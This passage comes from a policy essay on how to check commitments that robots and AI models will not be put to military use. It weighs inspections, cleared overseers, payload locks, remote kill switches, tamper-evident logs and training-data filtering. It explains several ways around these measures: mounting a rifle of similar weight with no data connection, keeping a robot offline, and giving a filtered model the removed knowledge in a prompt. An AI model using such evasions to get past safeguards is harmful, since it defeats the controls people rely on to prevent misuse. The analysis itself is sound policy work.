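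One attempt at inspection has already failed because of this objection. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside apparently civilian institutes. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would do little to catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Biology resembles robotics and AI more than nuclear power does, because every drug company has fermenters, which can make either vaccines or anthrax.

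One reply is that inspectors don't have to see everything. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, staff at a site facing a surprise inspection can cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a few rooms chosen at random. Inspections can also use an instrument that shows only a yes or a no. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and IAEA specialists worked on such devices to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing the weapon's design. For robots, inspectors could check a random sample of machines for weapon mounts and firing circuits without examining the mission data.

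This reply works best when the inspector has a narrow question about a physical object. It is weaker for AI models, because the inspector often needs the sensitive information itself, such as what an officer asked and why.

Another answer is to use inspectors with security clearances. OpenAI's arrangement with the Pentagon does something like this by having cleared employees help oversee the company's models. This protects the Pentagon's plans, but the overseers work for a company that the Pentagon pays, and they can't tell the public what they find. A neutral body with cleared staff would be more convincing, but the Pentagon seems unlikely to invite one in, given that it reacted badly to one question from Anthropic.

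Governments and companies may sometimes be right to put secrecy ahead of inspection, but then they can't expect others to trust their promise as much as an inspected one.

### Limits built into the product

A developer can also try to make the forbidden use difficult. This affects even owners who never signed anything, including thieves and second-hand buyers.

A payload lock would stop a robot from working with equipment its maker hadn't approved. The robot could check each accessory for a digital signature, much as some printers reject other companies' cartridges. It could also compare the weight on its back with the weight of the approved accessories, since a walking robot has to adjust to its load to stay balanced.

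A lock that refuses unapproved attachments can be evaded, because a gun can fire without a data connection to the robot. The Marines' rocket, for example, had its own remote trigger. Someone could strap on a rifle that weighs about as much as an approved camera and leave the data port empty. A lock strict enough to refuse all unknown loads would also stop a farmer from putting a basket on the robot, and a general-purpose robot that can't carry things isn't very useful. In Dallas, a lock would not have worked, because the robot's job was to handle explosives.

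A maker can disable a robot remotely only after learning that it has been misused, so this safeguard depends on some other means of detection. Owners can avoid it by staying offline, as they can with Spot's licence and DJI's flight restrictions. It also means that anyone who stole the maker's keys could switch off every robot in a hospital or on a battlefield.

Use logs can provide evidence of what a robot did, though they can't stop it from being misused. A robot can record its movements, its load and the commands it receives. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, an investigator with a saved copy of the latest fingerprint can later tell whether someone has altered or deleted entries up to that point. Logs like these would make the police reports in the Massachusetts bill much easier to check. They are less useful when the owner controls the only copy, and useless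 if nobody has a right to ask for it.

Scanning logs automatically for signs of weapons would produce many false alarms. Suppose 18 (an invented figure) of the 18,000 four-legged robots Unitree sold in 2025 carried guns, and a program was as accurate as the inspector in the calculation above. It would catch about 13 of the armed robots and wrongly flag about 900 others, so only one alarm in 70 would be real. The same accuracy can work well for inspecting a single suspicious funder but be almost unusable for screening a large population of mostly innocent owners.

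Developers can leave dangerous material out of an AI model's training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026 and made available for download 12 days later. It removed material about cyberattacks, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one lost about a sixth of its improvement and was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

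That limit is modest, but it made the product somewhat worse, and it still applies when someone runs the model offline, where a licence or an off switch has no effect. It probably worked poorly because hacking overlaps so much with ordinary programming. A model that is good at finding and fixing bugs has learned much of what it needs to exploit them. Vaynman and Volpe's problem of distinguishing uses arises here in choosing training data rather than during inspections.

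Filtering seems to work better when the dangerous knowledge is specialised. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of fairly small models. The models did much worse on questions about that subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They also resisted relearning the material when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of such text. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt, and an agent with a search tool might find it for itself.

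Nobody seems to have shown that filtering could keep a general-purpose model out of military work. A model needs to recognise vehicles to help drive a car, and it can use the same skill to find a tank.
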